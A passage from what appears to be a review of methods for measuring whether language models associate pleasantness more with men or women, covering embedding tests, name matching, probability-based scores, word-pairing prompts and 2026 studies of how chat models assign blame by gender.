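| BERT base | −0.44 | −0.59 | −0.43 | 1.00 |
| BERT large | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.37 |
| GPT | −0.35 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 (117M) | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 (345M) | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.05 |

The smaller GPT-2 favours male or female names depending on the list. Neither GPT-2 model shows the expected difference between flowers and insects, so their results for names mean little. BERT base and the first GPT model clearly show that difference, and five of their six results favour female names. But with whole-sentence vectors, BERT base favours male names on all three lists, most strongly for African American names (0.89).

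Tan and Celis conclude that pleasantness is not stereotypically associated with gender, and note that none of the negative effects were significant. However, their significance test was one-sided and could detect only an advantage for male names, so no advantage for female names could count as significant, however large. In static GloVe vectors, the effect for the original WEAT names was −1.31, strongly in favour of female names. With eight names on each side, this would very probably have been significant in a test in the other direction. The advantage for female names still may not hold for names in general, since the same vectors gave −0.63 for African American names and only −0.22 for European American names.

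Ethnicity had larger effects in the two models that passed the check. European American female names were more pleasant than African American female names by 0.98 in BERT base and 1.45 in GPT. For male names, the differences were 0.85 and 1.11.

Another problem is that Tan and Celis used only the vector of the first piece when a tokenizer split a name. GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so that vector contains no information from the rest of the name. If a tokenizer split "Latisha" into "Lat" and "isha", the test would measure only "Lat". Tokenizers split female and African American names more often, so this error affects those groups more.

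In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that a first name's gender and tokenization can each affect a BERT model's errors when the other is held constant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled it for each of 686 names. From these error patterns, they could distinguish white male names from white female names with more than 80% accuracy (chance would be about 50%), even when all the names were single tokens, but they could not distinguish single-token Asian male and female names. They could also distinguish names from the same demographic group that had different numbers of tokens. These results show that the error patterns differ, but not which names the model treats as more pleasant.

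### Names of famous people

The most famous person with a name can dominate a model's associations with it. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave the largest GPT-2 model the single word "Donald", and it assigned a 70.8% probability to "Trump" as the next word. The probability was still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", which is unlikely to be about the president. The original GPT, which was trained on fiction, never followed a first name given alone with the surname of someone in the news.

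Shwartz and colleagues then had the models write 50 passages for each of many common names, beginning with "[name] is a", and used a sentiment classifier to score how negative the passages were. In the largest GPT-2 model, the average score was 0.331, with a standard deviation of 0.077 across names. "Donald" scored 0.546 and "Hillary" 0.490. "Alice" had the most negative score, 0.620, so fame does not explain every extreme score.

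A single name like this can distort a short list. Replacing one of eight average-scoring male names with "Donald" raises the list's mean by (0.546 − 0.331) / 8, or about 0.027, which is roughly a third of the standard deviation between names. A comparison with eight average-scoring female names would then show a small to medium "gender" effect caused by one name's association with a politician.

### How context changes a name's gender

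A model can associate a name with a gender more strongly in one sentence than in another. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, built a gender direction in four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", over thousands of Wikipedia sentences and took the main direction along which the pairs differed. They projected 470 first names onto this direction. The correlation between a name's projection and the share of its US bearers who are female was 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B.

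A test of the effect of occupations used prompts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" and compared the vector for the first "Jody" with the vector for the second, which comes after the occupation. Mostly female occupations moved the name towards the female end, and mostly male ones moved it towards the male end. Names used by both sexes generally shifted the most.

The projections were also partly related to the models' behaviour. When An and colleagues put different names into the same biographies, Llama recognized dietitians more often if they had feminine names and pastors more often if they had masculine ones. Across 28 occupations, the size of this bias correlated moderately (0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral) with how closely a name's projection tracked the model's predictions. But the projections did not reflect the bias for some occupations, including nurses.

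Although An and colleagues did not measure valence, their results matter for valence tests because a sentence that mentions a job can change both the apparent gender of a name and the pleasantness of the surrounding text. A test should therefore put male and female names in identical sentences and include several kinds of context.

### Name tests from 2026

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025," and collected 300,000 answers. All five models in their results favoured female names. The odds that a model chose the second name were lower by a factor of between 1.28 and 2.20 when that name was male rather than female. The analysis adjusted for the names' popularity and ethnicity, so these are unlikely to explain the preference.

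However, a model may choose a name because it fits the sentence, even if the sentence is unpleasant. Mistral, for instance, chose female names especially often for "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse". The order of the options mattered far more than gender, since the models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the name listed first as the one listed second. The paper lists different versions of Llama and Gemma in its methods than in its results, so their sizes are uncertain.

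Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether tokenization affects how models describe people. They formed 200 pairs of names with the same typical gender and ethnicity and with similar numbers of bearers and letters. One name in each pair was a single token, and the other consisted of two or three. The prompts gave both people the same qualifications or symptoms and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers estimated the probabilities of selected adjectives from a middle layer and calculated

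S = Σ P(a) w(a),

where P(a) is the probability of adjective a and w(a) is its weight. For fellowship applicants, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13.

Averaged over three models, single-token names scored higher than multi-token names by 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring and 0.051 for loans. Most of this difference came from Qwen3-4B, where the gap for fellowships was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 in Ministral-3B. In a medical setting, single-token names were more strongly associated with words such as "worried" and "ill", so having a single token did not make a name more pleasant in general. The gaps for hiring and medical assessment reversed by the final output, so a difference in a middle layer may not predict the model's answer.

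### A gender gap caused by frequency

In the following invented example, a name's valence score depends only on how often the name appears in text, not on gender. Each tenfold increase in frequency adds 0.1 to the score.

| Occurrences in text | Valence score | Male names | Female names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

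The male names average (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.50, and the female names average (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.40. The standard deviation of all eight scores is about 0.087, so d = 0.10 / 0.087, or about 1.15. This would count as a large advantage for male names, even though a male and a female name with the same frequency always have the same score.

Matching male and female names by frequency removes the difference. If a researcher pairs a male and a female name that each appear 100,000 times, and another pair that each appear 10,000 times, both groups average 0.45. But this leaves only two pairs and discards half the names, including the most common male name and the rarest female one.

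Male names are more common in this example, so frequency would make them score as more pleasant. Where female names score as more pleasant instead, as in BERT base, this effect cannot be the cause and may hide part of the difference.

### How to match names

*It's All in the Name* (2019) matches male and female names on how strongly they indicate gender as well as on frequency, so that "Taylor" is not paired with a name that almost only men have. It represents each name by two numbers, its count for its main gender and its count for the other. An algorithm then pairs male and female names to minimize the total distance between partners.

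*Counter-GAP* (2023) pairs names using their frequency in 55 countries. It gives a shared country priority over similar popularity, so a rare name may be paired with a popular one from the same country rather than a rare one from elsewhere. This keeps the cultural background similar, but in a valence test it could leave a large difference in frequency between the two names.

Nayeem and Rafiei's formula covers more properties. They used it to pair names of the same gender, but it also works for a male name m and a female name f from the same ethnic group:

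D = |ln nₘ − ln n_f| + 0.25 |Lₘ − L_f| + 1.5 |rₘ − r_f| + 1.5 |gₘ − g_f| + 0.25c.

Here n is the name's frequency, L is its number of letters, r is the share of its bearers who belong to the ethnic group, and g is the share who have its main gender. The last term, c, is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 if they are the same. A smaller D means a closer match.

Suppose a male name appears 20,000 times, has six letters, and has r = 0.90 and g = 0.99. A female name appears 15,000 times, has seven letters and a different first letter, and has r = 0.85 and g = 0.98. Then D = 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.015 + 0.25 = 0.88. Another female name that matched the male name in everything but frequency, appearing only 2,000 times, would have D = 2.30, so the first is the better match. The weights are a matter of judgement, and careful researchers would check whether their result holds under other reasonable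 choices.

To test how a model associates gender with pleasantness, researchers should measure how often each name appears in the model's training text or in similar text, since the number of people who have the name can be misleading. The two names in a pair should have the same number of tokens in the model under test and should have been popular in the same decades. Researchers should exclude names that are ordinary words or that the model readily completes with a famous surname.

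Tests with matched names show whether gender itself is associated with pleasantness, but they can understate how differently a model treats men and women in practice. If a model treats rare names or names split into several tokens worse, women will be affected more often because more of their names are rare or split. An and Rudinger point out that unequal treatment would be unfair even if tokenization were its main cause. An audit of a hiring system should therefore also test names in the proportions found among real applicants.

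## Tests based on word probabilities and word choice

A language model uses its vectors to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and these probabilities determine what it writes. Several tests therefore examine the probabilities or the model's answers instead of the vectors. Some compare the probabilities of words such as "he" and "she" in a sentence, and others ask a chat model to match words with people. These tests do not require researchers to choose a layer or a measure of similarity. Those that use only prompts also work on commercial models whose vectors outsiders cannot see.

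Researchers have so far learned little about gender and pleasantness from these tests. They have mostly used them to study gender stereotypes about careers, mathematics and science, or the pleasantness of other groups, such as Black and white people. The most relevant result comes from BERT, in which pleasant and unpleasant traits leaned towards "he" almost equally often.

### Probabilities divided by a prior

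BERT's developers trained it to fill in blanks, so a researcher can give it a blank followed by "is wonderful" and read off the probabilities of "he" and "she". The raw probabilities can mislead, because "he" may be the likelier word whatever follows it. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this by dividing each probability by a prior, which is the probability of the same pronoun when the trait is blank too. Their score compares the logarithms of the two ratios:

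score = ln [p(she) / prior(she)] − ln [p(he) / prior(he)].

In this invented example, "wonderful" raises the probability of both pronouns.

| Pronoun | Prior | Probability before "is wonderful" | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.000 | 0.693 |
| he | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 | 0.118 |

The score favours "she" by 0.693 − 0.118, or about 0.58, even though "he" is still more than twice as likely, because the score measures how much the trait changes the probabilities.

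A test of valence needs both pleasant and unpleasant traits, because unpleasant traits may lean towards "she" just as "wonderful" does. Suppose that before "is terrible" the probability is 0.15 for "she" and 0.40 for "he". The score is then 0.41 in favour of "she". "Wonderful" and "terrible" both lean female, and only the difference between their scores, about 0.17, concerns pleasantness. The priors are the same in both scores, so they cancel out of the difference and the test does not need them.

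Kurita and colleagues applied their score to 234 positive and 292 negative traits, and found that 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative traits leaned towards "he". This difference of 1.1 points is not statistically significant; with lists of this length, it would have to be about seven points. Most job titles (88.5%) and technical skills (84.0%) also leaned towards "he". These results fit a masculine default that remains even after dividing by the prior, and they provide no evidence that BERT associates either gender more strongly with pleasantness.

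The percentages do not rule out a difference either, because they ignore how strongly each trait leans male or female. If the positive traits leaned slightly male and the negative ones strongly male, the percentages could match even though the model clearly associated "she" more with pleasantness. The average score for each list would show this, but Kurita and colleagues reported only the percentages. Such counts also vary greatly between methods and models. For example, most traits leaned female in the static embeddings of Charlesworth and colleagues.

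The probability score appears more sensitive than cosine similarity. When Kurita and colleagues used cosine similarity in BERT's final layer, the difference in pleasantness between flowers and insects was not statistically significant (d = 0.67). With the probability score, the difference was significant (d = 0.87). They also found significant associations of men with careers (d = 1.13), mathematics (d = 0.85) and science (d = 0.96), but they did not test men and women with the WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words.

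They then checked whether the score was related to errors in a practical task. A system built on BERT had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, or whether it referred to neither. The system gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, although "neither" was correct about equally often for both. For female pronouns, this probability tended to be higher when the passage's topic leaned male, but the correlation was only 0.21.

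### The Fill-Mask Association Test

Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, also used blanks, but made each test a complete statement. To compare attitudes to flowers and insects, he had 12 models from the BERT family fill the blank in sentences such as "I … rose" with "like" or "dislike". The score for each flower or insect t is

score(t) = ln P("like") − ln P("dislike").

These scores cannot be interpreted individually, because a model may assign "like" a higher probability than "dislike" for almost everything. Bao therefore subtracted the average score for insects from the average for flowers and divided by the standard deviation. Comparing flowers with insects makes a prior unnecessary, as in the example with "wonderful" and "terrible".

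He repeated each test with "notice" and "ignore", which also differ in pleasantness but express attention rather than liking. The table shows the effect sizes, averaged over sentences that began with "I" and with "Most people". A positive number means the models favoured "like" or "notice" more for the first group.

| Groups compared | "Like" or "dislike" | "Notice" or "ignore" |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.37 | 0.08 |
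| Musical instruments and weapons | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| European American and African American names | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Younger and older people's names | 0.68 | −0.28 |

The models associated European American names more with being liked and African American names more with being noticed. A WEAT cannot distinguish these relations because it measures only how close two words are.

Bao's gender tests concerned stereotypes. The models filled the blank in sentences like "Most … prioritize career goals" by choosing between paired gender terms, such as "men" and "women". They associated men more strongly with careers than with family (d = 1.02), and more strongly with mathematics (0.44) and science (0.32) than with the arts. Bao did not test whether the models associated being liked more with men or with women.

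He could have done so with almost no extra work, because the 64 names in his race test include 36 male and 28 female ones. He has published his data, so another researcher could compare the scores by gender within each ethnic group. The test can also use names that a tokenizer splits, because BERT fills the blank with "like" or "dislike" rather than the name. BERT may still represent those names less accurately, so the matching described in the previous section would still be necessary.

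Gender terms would be harder to test this way because "I like women" can express sexual attraction as well as a favourable opinion, and online text used to train a model probably contains both senses. Sentences such as "I … my sister" and "I … my brother" would largely avoid the problem.

The test also requires several models. Bao measured how well the 12 models agreed on the probabilities, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For the attitude tests, the reliability of a single model was between 0.66 and 0.69. For the gender tests on mathematics and science, reliability was about 0.35 for a single model and 0.87 for the average of all 12. One model's result on gender may therefore be a poor guide to the others' results.

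*Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Bao and Gries, 2024) came closer to evaluating men and women. It used the same 12 models to study the warmth and competence of Asian and Black men and women, with phrases such as "are warm" and "are cold". The models associated Asian men with being friendly more than Black men, and Asian women more than Black women. But the test compared the probabilities of "Asian" and "Black" filling a blank in sentences that already contained "men" or "women". This design would not reveal whether the models associated women in general with warmth, because such an association could leave the probabilities of the two words unchanged.

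### RPAM

BERT can fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, but GPT models and most chat models predict only the next word. Hodel and colleagues developed the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) for these models. The word ratings from Mistral-7B-Instruct mentioned earlier come from this method.

The researcher first puts a target word, such as "woman", into the template "These words are associated: woman and". The model then produces a raw score, z, for every word that could come next. RPAM keeps only the scores of the attribute words, such as the WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and converts them into shares that add up to 1:

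p(v, t) = exp z(v, t) / Σ exp z(u, t).

Here t is the target, v is one attribute word, and the sum runs over all the attribute words u. The target's valence is the average share of the pleasant words minus the average share of the unpleasant ones. To compare two groups of targets, RPAM uses the WEAT's effect size formula, with shares in place of cosine similarities.

In the following invented example, there are only four attribute words.

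| Possible next word | Raw score after "woman" | Share | Raw score after "man" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.53 |
| gift | 2 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.20 |
| abuse | 1 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.20 |
| jail | 0 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.07 |

"Man" has the higher raw score for every word, as it might under a masculine default. But "woman" has the higher valence, at 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38, compared with about 0.37 − 0.14 = 0.23 for "man". Converting the scores to shares removes the general advantage of "man" and leaves the balance between pleasant and unpleasant words.

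This conversion was essential. In GPT-2, the correlation between RPAM's valence scores for 399 words and human ratings was 0.79 with the conversion and −0.37 without it. With a second template, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.02. A likely reason is that the attribute words as a group are much more probable after some targets than after others, which hides the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. Hodel and colleagues liken the version without the conversion to the score of Kurita and colleagues, but the comparison is inexact because that score divides by a prior.

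In the two Mistral models, the rank correlation between RPAM and the human ratings was about 0.70. Mistral-7B-Instruct's own ratings of these words correlated at 0.73 with RPAM and 0.89 with the human ratings, so asking the model to rate ordinary words reproduced human judgement better than RPAM did. Direct ratings may be less informative for "woman" and "man", because developers train chat models to be careful when they evaluate social groups.

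RPAM also reproduced all ten associations from the original WEAT paper in each of the three main models. But Hodel and colleagues chose the templates partly by checking which ones reproduced these associations and the human ratings in GPT-2, so the GPT-2 results are not an independent test. The researchers also expected a difference in all ten comparisons, so the results cannot show whether RPAM would correctly find no difference between equally pleasant groups. This matters for a contrast as small as the one between men and women.

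Three of the ten tests involved gender. They covered careers and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts, but not pleasantness. The data already contain everything needed to test gender and pleasantness, including eight male terms, eight female terms and the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Such a test would also need little computing time, since all the main experiments took about an hour on one graphics processor.

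The test would be especially useful in GPT-Neo and T5, where Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues found opposite effects: GPT-Neo favoured male terms and T5 favoured female terms. Hodel and colleagues tried RPAM on small versions of both models. Depending on the template, its correlations with human ratings were 0.69 and 0.75 in GPT-Neo and 0.69 and 0.60 in T5. If RPAM showed the same contrast between the models, the unusual phrases in the 2023 study would be a less likely cause. RPAM does not work on models whose developers withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

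### Asking chat models to pair words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, designed a test that needs only a model's written answers. The prompt gives a chat model a list of words in random order and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one version, the names are Julia and Ben, and the words concern weddings and offices. The score is

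bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. If a model gives Julia three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. This example comes from the paper, but the formula printed there divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35. Both versions always give the same direction of bias.

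Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes. They found bias on 19, even though GPT-4 had shown little or none on standard benchmarks. In one answer, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The models also associated women with the home, the humanities and words that imply little power, such as "supporter". The power test relates to dominance and is weak evidence about valence, because being a supporter can be pleasant.

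The researchers tested pleasant and unpleasant words with race but not with men and women. For men and women, the score would be the share of pleasant words the model assigned to "woman" plus the share of unpleasant words it assigned to "man", minus 1. If a model assigned "woman" seven of eight pleasant words and five of eight unpleasant ones, leaving three unpleasant words for "man", it would score 7/8 + 3/8 − 1 = 0.25 in favour of women. A model that assigned every word to "man" would score 0, so a masculine default alone would not affect the result.

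*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a very similar test for transgender people, run in English and Spanish on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models mostly paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative words with "transgender", but showed no bias when asked explicitly. Replacing these two labels with "woman" and "man" would produce the missing test for women and men.

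Results from older models may not hold for chat models. In all five models from the 2023 study, a description's vector was less associated with pleasantness when the description included "homosexual" than when it included "heterosexual". Bai and colleagues found the opposite in the chat models they tested, which favoured gay people both when pairing words and when making decisions. Chat training may have changed or reversed the association, and could have done the same for gender, though the models also differ in size and training data.

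Because the model has to choose one label for every word, the score does not show how strong an association is. If the probability of "woman" were 51% after each pleasant word and 49% after each unpleasant one, a model that always writes the more likely label would score 1, the maximum. Each choice in an answer also depends on the earlier ones, because the labels the model has already written are part of its input. Once it has put "white" after "marvelous" and "black" after "horrible", it may continue the pattern. Repeating the test with one word at a time would show how much this affects the score.

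Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with those from the human Implicit Association Test, which measures reaction times. They did find that the scores predicted GPT-4's decisions. They had GPT-4 pair words and then make a related choice, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. When the bias score was 1 higher, the odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high. A score based on OpenAI's embedding models predicted the choices less well, which fits other evidence that measures of vectors are often weakly related to behaviour. But both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may partly have made its choices consistent with the pairings it had just written.

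Newer models still show stereotypes on this test. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used medical stereotypes and reports average scores of 0.40 for gender and 0.61 for race. The overall average was higher in ChatGPT-4o (0.45) than in the very small Qwen3-0.6B (0.22), and Bai and colleagues had also found larger biases in larger models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the score can fall when a model reasons before it answers. Researchers should therefore state whether reasoning was on.

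### Networks of free associations

In a free association task, a person or model gives the first words that come to mind after a cue, without having to choose between two groups. *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* contains such responses from Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. The models gave three words for each of about 12,000 cues, 100 times per cue, as people had done for an earlier dataset.

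In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella turned these answers into networks. Each word is a point, and a line connects it to the words that people or models gave in response. A line has more weight if the response was more frequent. To measure how strongly "woman" is associated with other words, the researchers gave it some activation and let it spread through the network. At every step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the connecting lines.

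For example, suppose "woman" starts with 100 units of activation and has two neighbours, "mother" with a weight of 30 and "beauty" with a weight of 10. In the first step, "woman" keeps 50 units and passes on the rest in proportion to the weights, so "mother" receives 37.5 and "beauty" 12.5. In the next step, "mother" and "beauty" pass on half of theirs, so activation reaches words that were not direct responses to "woman". Abramski and colleagues then adjusted the final values so that words would not score highly just because they had many connections.

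For gender, the researchers started from five pairs of terms, such as "mother" and "father", and compared the activation of 25 stereotypically female and 25 stereotypically male adjectives. The human network and all three model networks showed gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's.

The two lists differ in pleasantness, so this result is easy to mistake for one about valence. The female list includes "cheerful", "kind", "honest" and "pleasant" itself, along with a few unpleasant words such as "nagging". The male list includes "courageous" and "confident" but also "greedy", "hostile" and "reckless". A model that associated women with pleasant words of every kind would therefore seem to show the female stereotype. But a model could show that stereotype without associating women with pleasant words outside the list, such as "sunrise" or "diploma".

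The researchers also traced paths between particular words. In both the human and the Haiku network, more unpleasant words lay between "feminine" and "forceful" than between "masculine" and "compassionate". The researchers suggest that people may judge women more harshly than men for departing from a stereotype. This is only a hypothesis about women and men in general, because the comparison used one pair of words for each gender.

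Abramski and colleagues measured valence for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but not for gender. They took human pleasantness ratings for the words in each network and tested whether words that a group's name activated more strongly tended to be more pleasant. The human network showed almost no difference by sexual orientation, while in Llama 3's network "gay" and "lesbian" were more strongly associated with pleasant words than "bisexual" was. The same analysis would work for gender without any new answers from the models, because the researchers had already calculated how strongly "woman", "man" and the other gender terms activated every word in the networks. They would only need to compare these values with the pleasantness ratings.

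## How chat models describe and judge men and women

Researchers can ask a chat model to describe a person, advise on a quarrel or score a job application, then compare its answers when the person is a man and when the person is a woman. Studies from 2026 of blame, violence and job applications mostly found that models favoured women. But some older models offered women lower salaries, and a test of likability found no clear difference between men and women.

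### Sentiment and regard

The simplest measure of a text is its sentiment, or how positive or negative its tone is. A researcher has a model complete many prompts about men and women, then uses a second program to score the completions, as in Shwartz and colleagues' study of first names.

A text's tone can differ from how favorably it presents a person. "He wept as he carried the child out of the fire" has a sad tone but makes the man look good. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), an early study of bias in generated text, therefore used a measure called regard, which scores how favorably a text presents a person.

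*BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a large benchmark. It contains about 20,000 prompts from Wikipedia, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able", according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Programs score the models' completions for sentiment, regard, toxicity and emotion, and human raters check the scores. Because the prompts are about real people, the men and women in them differ in more than gender. If the women had happier careers, a model could write more cheerfully about them without having a general bias toward women.

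The program that scores a chat model's answers may itself treat men and women differently. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) asked four small chat models to rate how strong the emotion was in sentences such as "Alonzo feels miserable". All four gave slightly higher ratings when the person was female. Most recent studies keep the text the same except for gender, but many still rely on a model to score the answers.

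### Questions without an answer

Kumar and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether models associate pleasantness more with men or women. They gave the models a sentence such as "Gloria lives in the same city with Larry" and asked a question the sentence does not answer, such as who was the teacher. Some questions had positive undertones and others had negative ones. The table shows how often the models chose the woman, excluding answers that named neither person.

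| Model | Woman chosen, positive questions | Woman chosen, negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 64% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 51% |
| Llama-8B | 66% | 48% |

The Llama model clearly associated women more with the positive questions, while Phi-3.5 hardly distinguished between the two kinds of question. The fourth model, TinyLlama, almost never gave a usable answer. Some questions concern jobs, so stereotypes about who does which work could explain part of the difference.

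In another test, the models guessed who had said each of 10,000 toxic sentences that gave no clue to the speaker's gender. Llama-8B chose a man for 82% of them and a woman for 15%. A general tendency to assume that people are male could explain most of this result, rather than a link between men and unpleasantness. The test included no harmless sentences for comparison, and when the same model filled in missing pronouns in ordinary sentences about people at work, it also chose male ones about five times as often as female ones.

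### Blame in everyday conflicts

Sharma and colleagues collected 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. Each post involved one other party and had at least 70% agreement among voters. GPT-4o rewrote each conflict in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other party. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

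Each model had about 45,000 comparisons between versions that differed in one person's gender. A change favoured women if the model excused a female poster but blamed a male one, or if it blamed the poster only when the other party was a woman. The net shift is the percentage of comparisons in which the change favoured women minus the percentage in which it favoured men.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Changes that favoured women | Net shift towards women |
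|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2% |

Some verdicts would have changed even if the gender had not. When Sharma and colleagues had Qwen-32B judge the same texts five times each, 6–8% of its verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, two verdicts on the same text would disagree about a tenth of the time. Random changes should favour men and women equally often, so they raise the number of changed verdicts but leave the net shift about the same, which makes the net shift the better measure of how much gender matters.

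The other party's gender mattered much more than the poster's. In one story, the poster refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. Three of the models excused a male poster when the partner was his boyfriend but blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend. The next table shows how often each model blamed the poster in each version.

| Model | Man against man | Man against woman | Woman against man | Woman against woman |
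|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

Sharma and colleagues also estimated these effects with a regression. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 in Qwen-32B, 3.5 in the DeepSeek model, 8.1 in Llama and 9.2 in GPT-5 mini. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds by 9% (Qwen-32B) to 52% (Llama).

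The odds ratio of 9.2 for GPT-5 mini is much larger than the ratio calculated from the overall percentages, which rise from 14% to 23%. Odds are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame, so those percentages correspond to odds of 0.16 and 0.30, a ratio of only 1.8. The regression gives a higher figure because it compares versions of the same story. Most stories are so clear-cut that gender never changes the verdict, which makes the difference in the overall percentages smaller. The regression's assumptions also affect its figure. A simpler estimate is 5.1, the 2,263 verdicts that became harsher when the other party became a woman divided by the 447 that became milder. The percentages are easier to interpret for someone asking GPT-5 mini for a verdict. Out of 100 men, the model blames about nine more if the other party is a woman.

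The harsher verdict was sometimes at least as reasonable as the more lenient one. All four models were lenient, blaming the poster in only 4–25% of cases. Forum readers had blamed the poster in 44% of the posts that Llama judged more harshly when the other party was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts whose verdict never changed. In that 44%, Llama agreed with the readers when the other party was a woman but excused the same conduct towards a man.

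### Romance, culture and the rewritten stories

More than half of the posts that drew harsher verdicts when the other party was a woman were about romantic partners. Changing one partner's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex, which could affect the verdict by itself. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance. A female other party still raised the odds of blame in every model, but by a factor of about 2.1 to 4.2 instead of 2.7 to 9.2. The effect of a female poster remained significant in three of the four models.

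The researchers also told three of the models to answer as a person from one of 19 countries, including Norway and Pakistan. For every country, the models assigned more blame when the other party was a woman. The size of the effect was not clearly related to a country's gender equality, although Krys and colleagues had found that the human preference for women's faces was smaller in more equal societies. The difference may arise because a model told to answer as a Norwegian does not judge as Norwegians do.

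Rewriting the stories with GPT-4o also introduced errors. In a check of 50 rewrites, the other party always had the intended gender, but the poster did not in 8%. Such errors would make the poster's gender seem to matter less than it does, though they are far too rare to explain why the other party's gender mattered so much more.

Some rewrites also changed more than the poster's gender. GPT-4o's instructions were to change the partner's gender too, and to move a pregnancy to another character when necessary. In one example from the instructions, a man's pregnant wife is exhausted and his sister tells her to stop complaining. In the rewritten version, the poster is a woman, and she is the one who is pregnant and criticized, so a model might sympathize with her for reasons other than her gender. However, only 167 of the posts were about babies, so stories like this probably had little effect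 on the results.

A subtler risk is that GPT-4o's rewrites made conduct sound slightly worse when it affected a woman. Human raters found the rewrites natural (4.2 out of 5) and coherent (4.4), but they saw only one version at a time, so they could not have noticed such a difference. All four models judged the same rewrites, so their agreement does not rule out this problem.

### How harshly models speak to men and women

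Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, avoided this risk by writing their 1,298 stories without gender, then mechanically adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of each. In each story, the user confesses to bad behaviour, such as diverting money meant to feed jointly owned bees over the winter, and asks whether it was reasonable.

Ten models answered, and Gemini-3-Pro scored the answers. One score measured how often a model placed all the blame on the user. The table gives this score for five of the models.

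| Model | Close relationships, men | Close relationships, women | Public conflicts, men | Public conflicts, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 89% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 77% | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 61% | 71% | 66% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 83% |

Across all ten models, men received full blame more often than women, by an average of 23 percentage points in close relationships and 6 points in public conflicts. Answers to men also contained more condemning words and fewer sympathetic ones than answers to women. The gaps tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious.

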